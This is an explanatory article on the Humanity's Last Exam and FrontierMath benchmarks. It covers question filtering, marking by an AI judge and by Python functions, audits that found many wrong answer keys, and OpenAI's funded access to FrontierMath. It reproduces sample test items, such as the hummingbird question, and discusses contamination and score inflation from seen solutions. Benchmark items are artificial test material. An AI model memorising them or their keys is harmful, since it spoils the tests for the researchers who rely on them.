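# Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath as evidence of expert-level AI

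## How the two tests are built and marked

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and FrontierMath are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that researchers use to score and compare AI models. HLE has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, released it in January 2025. FrontierMath contains only mathematics, up to research level. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, built it with money from OpenAI and announced it on 8 November 2024.

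By 2024, older exams had become too easy for the leading language models, which scored above 90% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and on GSM-8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. Researchers call a test saturated when the top models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Most models initially scored only a few per cent on HLE and FrontierMath. Scores have risen steeply since then, and AI companies now quote them when they launch a model, so it matters how the two tests are built and marked.

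Both tests use closed-ended questions, which have one short answer fixed in advance. Software can mark thousands of such answers at little cost, but the format excludes some kinds of expert work. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced HLE, reprints the instructions given to the test's reviewers. Reviewers were to give a score of zero to any question that asked for a proof, an explanation or a new theory, because the organisers had no good way to mark the replies.

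### Writing and filtering HLE

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

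Contributors had to supply each question with its answer and a written solution. Questions had to be original and hard to look up, and could draw on the contributor's own unpublished research. Mathematics makes up 41% of the final set, biology and medicine 11%, and the humanities and social sciences together 9%. Of the questions, 24% are multiple-choice with five or more options, and the rest call for a short exact answer. About 14% include an image that the model has to interpret.

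One ecology question in HLE describes, in anatomical terms, an oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail, set in the sheet of tendon of the muscle that lowers the tail. It then asks, "How many paired tendons are supported by this sesamoid bone?" The answer must be a number. This question is representative of those in HLE that are difficult because they require a fact few people have ever needed. Many of the mathematics questions instead require long reasoning.

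Before any reviewer saw a question, the submission system tested it on leading models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. The system rejected an exact-answer question if any model answered it correctly. A multiple-choice question could still pass if only one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

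Human reviewers then assessed the questions in two rounds. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the reviewers came from Outlier, the company's platform for expert workers, and all had a graduate degree in their field. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, with a score from 0 to 5 and comments that the contributor could use to revise it. In the second, the organisers and a group of the more thorough reviewers picked the best questions. They marked down questions that were hard only because they needed heavy calculation or running code, which the models under test could not do.

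Answer checking was the weak point. The instructions allowed reviewers three to five minutes for a typical review, and they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five. For a question about hummingbird tendons, or about a result that the contributor had seen only in their own laboratory, the answer key (the reference answers used in marking) depended largely on trusting the contributor. Later audits disputed many of the answers.

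The first public release of Humanity's Last Exam had 2,700 questions, by Scale AI's count. The organisers then offered bounties for errors until 21 March 2025 and removed questions with confirmed errors. They also checked by hand the questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and dropped those that a simple search could answer. They replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool. On 3 April 2025 they finalised the set at 2,500 questions, and the models' scores barely changed.

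Anyone can download those 2,500 questions with their answers, so a model's training data may include them, or the model may find them online during the test. Because of this risk, known as contamination, the organisers kept back a private set of similar questions, and they made a second private set from contributions that arrived after the release. A model that scored much higher on the public questions than on the private ones would probably have learned those particular questions. But Scale AI's page, last updated in August 2025, listed no scores on private questions, so outsiders could not make the comparison.

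### How another AI model marks HLE

Each model receives the same instruction to give an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then judges the response by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the answer key, allowing a small margin of error for numbers. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer.

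A simple comparison of text would not do, because one answer can take many forms. In an example from Phan and colleagues the answer key has

$$\frac{\cos(\pi/n)}{2\,(1+\cos(\pi/n))}$$

and the model under test has written

$$\frac{\cot(\pi/n)}{2\cot(\pi/2n)}.$$

These are equal by a half-angle identity, which the judge works through before accepting the answer. Scale AI warns that a different judge model or differently worded instructions could change the verdict in borderline cases such as rounding. The judge scores only the final answer, so a right answer gets the same score even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

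### First scores, and what the filter did to them

Phan and colleagues tested eight models on the final 2,500 questions. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could not read images, so they were tested only on the text questions.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | On the filter panel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 87 | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | yes |
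| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 | 82 | no |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 8.5 | 73 | no |
| o3-mini, high effort (text only) | 13.4 | 80 | no |

These low scores are partly a result of how the organisers chose the questions. They discarded any question that a panel of models could answer. Four of the eight models tested were on that panel, so in principle they should have scored close to zero. They did a little better because models do not give the same answer every time. If o1 gets a certain question right on one try in ten, for example, the question will survive a single screening nine times in ten, and o1 will still have a one-in-ten chance of answering it correctly in the real test.

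A model that guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank could expect up to 20% of 24%, or just under 5% of the whole test. Half the models in the table scored less than that. They can hardly have known less than a random guesser, but the filter had kept the multiple-choice questions that led models to choose wrong options. The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), therefore calls the low scores "partially by design" and warns against reading much into small changes near zero.

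The filter does not fully explain the low scores, though. Grok 2 was not on the panel and still scored only 3.0%, well below o1, which was. In 2024, different companies' models mostly failed the same questions. The launch scores cannot measure how far those models were from a human expert, since nobody chose the questions to be representative of what experts know.

The third column of the table measures something else. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that of all the answers it gives with 50% confidence, half are right. To find the calibration error, one sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and combines the gaps as a root mean square:

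$$\text{calibration error}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b)^2}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero. GPT-4o had an error of 89% and an accuracy of 2.7%, so its stated confidence was typically about 90% even though nearly all its answers were wrong. Every model tested at launch had an error above 70%.

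Two features of the procedure push the calibration error up. If a response contains no confidence figure, the judge records 100%. More importantly, the filter selects for confident mistakes. A model that is right nine times out of ten when it claims 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if every question it got right is removed, it will look very overconfident on the rest. Models from outside the panel, which the filter affected less directly, had errors of 73% to 87%, so some real overconfidence seems likely. GPT-5, released in August 2025, after the questions were public, had an error of 50% and an accuracy of 25.3%.

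### FrontierMath: answers that are hard to guess

Epoch AI made its test difficult in a different way. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for the first version and kept them unpublished, according to the test's announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity and rated its difficulty. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at some of the research-level problems. Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw. Tao thought that, without a real expert in the area, the best option was someone like a graduate student in a related field, working with AI and algebra software.

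Every FrontierMath answer has to be an exact object that a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. It also has to be "guessproof", which Epoch AI defines as less than a 1% chance of getting the right answer without doing the mathematics. Reviewers look for shortcuts that would break this rule. Large numbers make good answers because a solver is very unlikely to guess a particular 20-digit integer.

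Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Tiers 1–3 had 300 problems and Tier 4 had 50 until 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI replaced that version (v1) with a corrected one (v2), which has 295 and 43. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems as samples and normally reports scores on the others.

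Tier 4 took shape at a meeting in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. Epoch AI's invitation, *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, called for problems "resistant to foreseeable AI". Epoch AI expected each participant to bring a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research, and to work on it with the colleagues closest to their field. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2026) recalls thirty people flying in. The brief was to invent problems that a professional mathematician would work on, or would hand to a collaborator, an experienced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted student. Like HLE, Tier 4 was developed against particular models of the time. According to Scientific American, the group spent two days trying hard questions on a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, and its success with some of them stunned the participants.

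Yang-Hui He also reproduces a public sample, by the number theorist Ken Ono. The problem defines two functions, one as an infinite sum and the other built from an infinite product. The solver must first find the smallest prime $\ell_1$ that satisfies four conditions from algebraic number theory, which also determine a second prime, $\ell_2$. The two primes fix a point at which the solver takes the limit $\alpha$ of a certain combination of the functions. Next comes $P$, the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that has $\alpha$ as a root, and $d$, the degree of the number field that contains all the roots of $P$. The answer is

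$$\Omega=\frac{(P(\ell_1)+P(\ell_2))^{\ell_2-1}}{d},$$

a single integer of some seventy digits. The last step has no mathematical interest of its own. It is there to squeeze the rest into one number, so that a slip anywhere along the way will almost certainly show.

Yang-Hui He says the answer to a FrontierMath problem had to be one exact number of at least 20 digits or so, which is narrower than Epoch AI's published rule. Answers take this form so that no one has to read a proof. First Proof, a project in which people check AI-written proofs, works in batches of ten problems because the checking takes so much time. FrontierMath can have hundreds of problems, but it does not require a proof or give credit for one. A model that finds a pattern in numerical experiments and relies on it without proof will get the point if the pattern holds.

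### Marking by a Python function

Marking FrontierMath requires no AI judge. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full procedure, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* repeats it for the harder tier. The model receives the problem and the type of answer it should return. It can reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time, with standard libraries for algebra, number theory and numerical work. It then submits a short Python function named `answer()`, which takes no input and returns the answer. Epoch AI's software runs the function, again for at most 30 seconds, and checks the result. The model scores one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong or missing one.

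A model may also use no more than 1,000,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes. At 660,000 it must submit whatever it has. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the limit on 13 November 2025, after models had begun to reach the old one more and more often. Epoch AI then retested only a selection of recent strong models, so some older scores were obtained under the old limit.

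A FrontierMath score depends on both the model and the scaffold (the prompt, tools, token limit and number of attempts). Epoch AI now uses different code from the code behind the launch results, and OpenAI has used its own for the scores it announced. Technical faults can also affect scores. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 private problems ran into connection errors and went straight to marking, where such cases generally count as wrong. Each of the 48 problems is worth about two percentage points.

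At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All could run Python and had ample time to think, but none solved more than 2% of the problems. This figure is similar to HLE's but easier to interpret, because the announcement doesn't mention Epoch AI discarding problems that models had solved, and guessing could have contributed almost nothing. The models of late 2024 did badly on FrontierMath mainly because they could not do the mathematics.

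## Wrong answers in the answer keys

A model that answers a question correctly gets no credit for it if the answer key is wrong. Auditors have found many wrong answers in the keys of both tests. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026. Published estimates of HLE's error rate range from about 15% to 29%, depending on the subjects covered and on what counts as an error.

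### FutureHouse's check of chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agents on HLE's chemistry and biology questions and noticed errors in the questions. It then had experts in the two fields compare the answers and written solutions with published research. A July 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, quotes FutureHouse's finding that peer-reviewed papers directly conflicted with the answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The check combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that both its experts and its software had validated.

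One disputed question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, element 118. Physicists have made only five atoms of it, and calculations predict that it would be a solid. Some chemists argue that it is too reactive to count as noble. Papers that list the noble gases in terrestrial matter, including one from 2002, leave it out. FutureHouse also objected that the question is trivia with little relevance to research.

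Another question is how long the contents of an ampule, a sealed container holding a single dose of a drug, remain usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour and cites the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. FutureHouse read the standard as applying the one-hour limit to single-dose vials and saying that pharmacists should use an ampule immediately, and an independent expert agreed. FutureHouse suspects that the mistake came from a misleading slide in an online presentation. AI research tools often find the same slide and give the same answer, so a model can get credit for repeating the mistake.

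The case against a third key is weaker. The question is what researchers have recorded adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, eating, and the key's answer is nectar. FutureHouse found no such record, and a study of stomach contents from the wider insect group found aphids and occasionally pollen. But the question's author mentions several papers, and one obscure observation would make the key right. A solver could also narrow the options to nectar and fungus, because all the others involve a New Zealand species and no one has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. The 29% probably includes some keys like this one, which are hard to confirm but may be correct.

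### How the model filter keeps wrong keys

FutureHouse blamed the model filter and the five-minute limit for checking solutions. In its view, together they rewarded trick questions that confused the people who wrote and reviewed them.

The filter would have raised the share of wrong keys even if every contributor had been honest and careful. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and the models on the filter panel can solve 70% of the other 950. The filter removes the 665 sound questions that the models solve and leaves 285. It also leaves all 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers one of these correctly does not match the key, and the system records a failure. Wrong keys now make up 50 of 335 questions, or 15%, when they were only 5% of the submissions. In general, if a share $e$ of submitted keys is wrong and the models solve a share $p$ of the sound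 questions, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-p)}.$$

Better models make this worse. If the panel could solve 90% of the sound questions, the same 5% would grow to 34%.

The denominator of the formula is the share of submissions that pass the filter. For HLE, that share is roughly 19%, since about 13,000 of more than 70,000 logged attempts passed. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key, about 27% of the questions that passed would have one, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. This estimate is rough, because contributors could rework a question and try again, and the human reviewers who came next may have removed more faulty questions than sound ones. Still, an error rate near 30% could arise even if careful experts made a mistake in only one of every twenty attempts.

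The calculation assumes that a model never matches a wrong key. A model can match one, as the ampule question shows, and on a multiple-choice question it can also do so by luck. If the panel matched a fifth of the wrong keys, the 15% in the first example would drop to 12%.

### The HLE team's estimates

The HLE team had offered bounties for finding errors and had students audit questions. The bounties ended months before FutureHouse published its findings. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement with the public set's answers at 15.4%. They also reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions, as FutureHouse had proposed, and found a rate of about 18%.

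Part of the gap between the HLE team's 18% and FutureHouse's 29% comes from different rules for flagging a question. If one dissenting expert were enough, the HLE team's figure for the same subset would rise to 25%, and the team regards that rule as close to FutureHouse's procedure. The low end of FutureHouse's margin of error is 25.3%, so the two groups nearly agree under similar rules, although they did not examine the same questions.

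Phan and colleagues say that this much disagreement is normal for expert-level tests, and that physicians, for example, often disagree about complex health topics. This is a good reason not to count every dispute as an error, but it's a weaker defence of the questions, because the instructions to reviewers required "an objectively correct, univocal answer". If specialists disagree about a question, a model that gives the minority's defensible answer loses the point, even if the minority is right. The HLE team also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the test open to continuing revision.

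### HLE-Verified

A much larger audit followed in February 2026, when researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. In the first, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, and several AI models attempted each question eight times to see whether they could reproduce the answer in the key. In the second, Alibaba's own experts accepted a question only if both its wording and its answer looked sound. They accepted 668 questions, or 27%.

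In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, without changing what each one was meant to test. AI models suggested further repairs, and Alibaba's experts chose the final version. They repaired 1,143 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. They could neither confirm nor fix the remaining 689, often because the answer depended on unstated conventions or on specialist knowledge they lacked.

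The 73% figure overstates how much of HLE is faulty, because many repairs changed only the written solution, which isn't used in marking. The uncertain group also includes most of the doubtful questions in engineering and the humanities, where Alibaba's experts could not reliably settle the answer. Where they could settle it, they often found plain mistakes. Among the questions that failed the first stage, 37% of the keys in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine were wrong.

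Some of the repairs are themselves open to argument. One question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes the next token and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects it. The question asks how often the target accepts when the same model plays both parts. The original key said less than always, because graphics chips run the two roles through different routines that round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, since the acceptance rate for a token $t$ is

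$$r=\min\left(1,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right)$$

and the two probabilities are equal when the models are identical. In theory the new key is right. An engineer who has watched the rounding errors on a real machine could still defend the old one.

A chemistry question had a clearer fault. It had no solution because no combination of the proteins and lipids could match the molecular masses it gave. With corrected masses, three proteins and three lipids add up to 101,553 daltons, and each lipid has the mass of cardiolipin, a fat found in cell membranes.

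Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, averaging five attempts per question. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions whose wording or key the researchers changed.

| Model | HLE (%) | HLE-Verified (%) | Changed questions, before (%) | Changed questions, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
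| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points overall, and their ranking stayed the same. Alibaba has an interest in the result because it makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals.

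The table also allows an estimate of how many questions had a fault that could affect a score. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the text-only set. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and the two Claude models also give 26%. This share is close to what FutureHouse found in chemistry and biology, but it covers all subjects and excludes the uncertain questions.

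After the repairs, most models did better on the changed questions than on the whole test. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the changed questions and 43.3% overall. The selection effect would produce this pattern, since a question of ordinary difficulty with a wrong key passes the filter as easily as a hard one. But Alibaba's experts could see AI models' answers while making the repairs. Where a question had two defensible answers, they may have favoured the models' answer, which would also raise the scores.

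Repairs also lowered the calibration error on the changed questions, from 63% to 28% for GPT-5.2 and from 70% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Part of the overconfidence that HLE records in recent models therefore came from confident, correct answers that were marked wrong.

### HLE-Diamond

Anyone who quotes an HLE score now has to say which version it comes from. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, used the original exam's 2,158 text-only questions, according to its *All evaluations*. In the current version of its overall ranking, the firm has replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original among its "legacy" tests, along with older exams such as MMLU-Pro.

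Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond as "refined and updated" and links to a copy under the Center for AI Safety's name. HLE-Diamond has 272 questions that include an image. It is public, like the original HLE, so more accurate answer keys don't reduce contamination. A higher score on HLE-Diamond than on the original HLE is not evidence of progress, because the selection of questions and the share with images have both changed.

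### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath had a higher rate of confirmed errors than HLE, even though other mathematicians reviewed its problems and it apparently had no filter like HLE's. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

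By the release of FrontierMath v2 on 12 June, Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and had removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. The total was 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, which was higher than the first estimate. Some errors may remain, because an AI reviewer is unlikely to flag a mistake that it shares with the problem's author.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A small error can be critical partly because of the answer format. When the answer is one enormous integer, an author who drops a sign halfway through the calculation produces a key that no correct solution can match. Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the errors, since they affected 38% of the research-level problems in Tier 4 and 43% of the problems in the easier tiers.

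FrontierMath's errors probably lasted longer because its problems were unpublished and few people could notice a mistake. Its faulty answer keys stayed in use for up to 19 months, whereas outsiders were disputing HLE's public answers within six months.

Epoch AI found that models ranked in a similar order on v2 but all scored higher. Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

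### What a perfect model could have scored

Wrong keys lower the highest possible score on a test. If a share $w$ of the keys is wrong and a model never matches a wrong one, a model that solves a share $q$ of the sound questions scores $q(1-w)$, and a perfect model scores $1-w$. If every problem that Epoch AI corrected or removed had been impossible to get right, the maximum on v1 would have been about 57% for Tiers 1–3 and 62% for Tier 4. Claude Fable 5's scores on v2 are far above both figures.

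A score of 40% on the old Tier 4 would therefore have meant that a model solved about 65% of the sound problems. If it did equally well on the repaired ones, it would score about 65% on v2 with no gain in ability. A different scaffold or token limit can also make a model's v1 and v2 scores differ, as can chance. The new Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, each worth 2.4 points, so the standard error is roughly 7 points for a model that solves about two thirds of such problems.

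Faulty keys distort high scores much more than low ones. The best score on FrontierMath at launch was 2%, and dividing it by the 57% maximum raises it only to 3.5%. By 2026 the distortion was large. On the old Tier 4, models that could solve 60% and 90% of the sound problems would have scored about 37% and 56%, which shrinks a gap of 30 points to 19. As models approached the maximum, their scores would have levelled off, and an observer unaware of the faulty keys could have mistaken this for a limit of the models.

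The maximum for HLE is harder to state, because experts dispute many answers in the key without agreeing that they are wrong. If all the disagreement that the HLE team found in the public set came from wrong answers in the key, a perfect model would score about 85%. The estimate from the HLE-Verified results is nearer 74%, or somewhat higher if the model matched some of the wrong answers. A model that scored well above this range on the original 2,500 questions would have to be giving many of the disputed answers. It might do so because some of them are right, because it made the same mistakes as the question writers, or because it had seen the key, all of which is online.

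## OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, and who had seen the questions

OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's answer key, which was never online. The company paid for the problems and owned them, but Epoch AI did not disclose this when it launched the test in November 2024. OpenAI's models may therefore have had an advantage on FrontierMath that rival models lacked. Any model could have such an advantage on HLE, whose questions and answers are public.

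### How OpenAI's role became public

The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss their problems by email or type them into online editors. Most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

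On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model, o3, with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. No earlier model had scored more than 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its paper. In an added line, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on FrontierMath, posting on LessWrong as "meemi", objected that Epoch AI had not told contributors about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that this had been a mistake. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, but that Epoch AI should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said it had agreed only verbally not to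 train its models on them.

Besiroglu also said that a held-out set of problems, which OpenAI had not seen, allowed Epoch AI to verify results independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the set was still being developed. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems.

The press reported the story within days. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims that human-level AI is near. Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about this, but one of its researchers, Nat McAleese, wrote on social media that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development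 of o1 or o3.

### What the contract allowed

Epoch AI then published the main terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the statements and solutions, except that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50 problems it was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

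Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. By then, OpenAI had commissioned another, harder set of problems, which became Tier 4. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot version of the test.

By March 2026, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, and Epoch AI withheld those of the other 20. OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the test after the June 2026 corrections.

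### Epoch AI's answers to its critics

Epoch AI largely conceded that it should have told contributors about the funding. Its contract barred it from naming OpenAI but not from saying that an AI company was paying, and it had told only some contributors that much. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they agreed to take part.

Critics also objected that one company had access its rivals lacked. Epoch AI pointed to the verbal agreement and the held-out set. In the comments on meemi's post, several people called for a written agreement, and one contributor replied that even this would not be very reassuring, because nobody could check whether OpenAI kept to it. A company that has the answers and promises not to train on the problems can still run the test as often as it likes while it develops a model, and keep whichever changes raise the score. Its models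 may then improve more at this kind of problem than at mathematics in general. OpenAI had little time to do this with o3, since work on the problems seems to have begun only a few months before the announcement.

The remaining complaint was that nobody outside OpenAI could check the 25% score. Epoch AI agreed and ran its own test when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

### Why OpenAI's scores were higher than Epoch AI's

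Epoch AI found that o3 solved about 10% of the problems. It published this result on 18 April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). A similar gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results had already appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of the problems on the first attempt with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. The 21-point difference is too large to be due to chance, because the standard error of Epoch AI's figure is only about 2 points.

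Epoch AI had not taken part in OpenAI's tests, so it could only suggest why the results differed. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computing time, or a different selection of problems. An early version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used the later set of 290.

The selection of problems can explain only part of the o3-mini gap. A score of 32% on 180 problems means about 58 correct answers. If the later set included all 180 and o3-mini had failed the other 110, it would still have scored 58 out of 290, or 20%, nearly twice what Epoch AI measured. The same calculation gives about 16% for o3, so the selection could explain more of that gap, but only if the added problems were far harder.

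Computing time is a more likely cause. In the December livestream, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a report reprinted by BusinessGhana. OpenAI also published a lower score for o3 that month, close to Epoch AI's result. Glazer read the records of o3-mini's high-scoring run and found extremely long chains of reasoning, in which the model often caught its own mistakes and started again. He knew of no way for the public to get that level of performance from the model.

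The released o3 was also a different model from the one demonstrated. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology.

None of these explanations requires cheating, and the low scores are some evidence against it. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems that Epoch AI used. A model that had memorised those solutions would not have needed a special scaffold or hours of computing to repeat them, so it should have done well in Epoch AI's test too.

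Gaps of this size are unusual. When Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with its own results, most agreed closely. FrontierMath problems take much longer and allow the use of code, which probably makes the score more sensitive to how a company runs the test.

### Comparing held-out problems with the rest

A model that learned solutions in training should do better on problems whose solutions its developer had than on held-out problems. The clearest published comparison is for GPT-5.4 Pro, which set a record in March 2026 with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. The counts below follow from the percentages in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

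| Tier | What OpenAI had | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | statements and solutions | 123 of 237 | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3 | statements only | 22 of 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | statements and solutions | 7 of 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4 | neither | 11 of 20 | 55% |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

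$$0.519-0.415\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.519\times0.481}{237}+\frac{0.415\times0.585}{53}}\approx0.10\pm0.15,$$

or from 4 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points against them.

These figures rule out wholesale memorisation, but a moderate advantage remains possible. A model that had memorised the solutions would have scored close to 100% on the 237 problems, including those with a wrong answer in the key. If the true gap is 10 points, OpenAI's access accounted for 8 or 9 points of the model's 50%, which could be enough to change the order of the leading models. Epoch AI would need about 390 problems in each group, more than the whole test contains, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10-point gap.

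Tier 4 is the cleaner test, though it is smaller. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had the statements of the held-out problems, so it could have worked out solutions or trained on similar problems. Both the held-out problems and the rest would then have been contaminated, and comparing their scores would not have revealed it. In Tier 4, OpenAI had neither the statements nor the solutions of the 20 held-out problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro did much better on those 20 than on the other 28. Chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. If the two groups are equally hard, OpenAI's access probably added no more than a few points.

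The held-out problems may be easier than the rest. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were in the held-out set. That is 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the rest. Both comparisons also came before the corrections of June 2026, and if wrong answer keys were more common in one group, they could have widened or narrowed the gaps. Testing other companies' models on the same two groups would help to settle this. If models from Anthropic and Google also did better on the 20 held-out problems, OpenAI's access would not explain the difference.

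Testing a model can expose the problems, because the tester usually has to send the problem statements to the developer's servers. A developer that kept records of these requests could read the statements, though not the solutions. Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, for data security.

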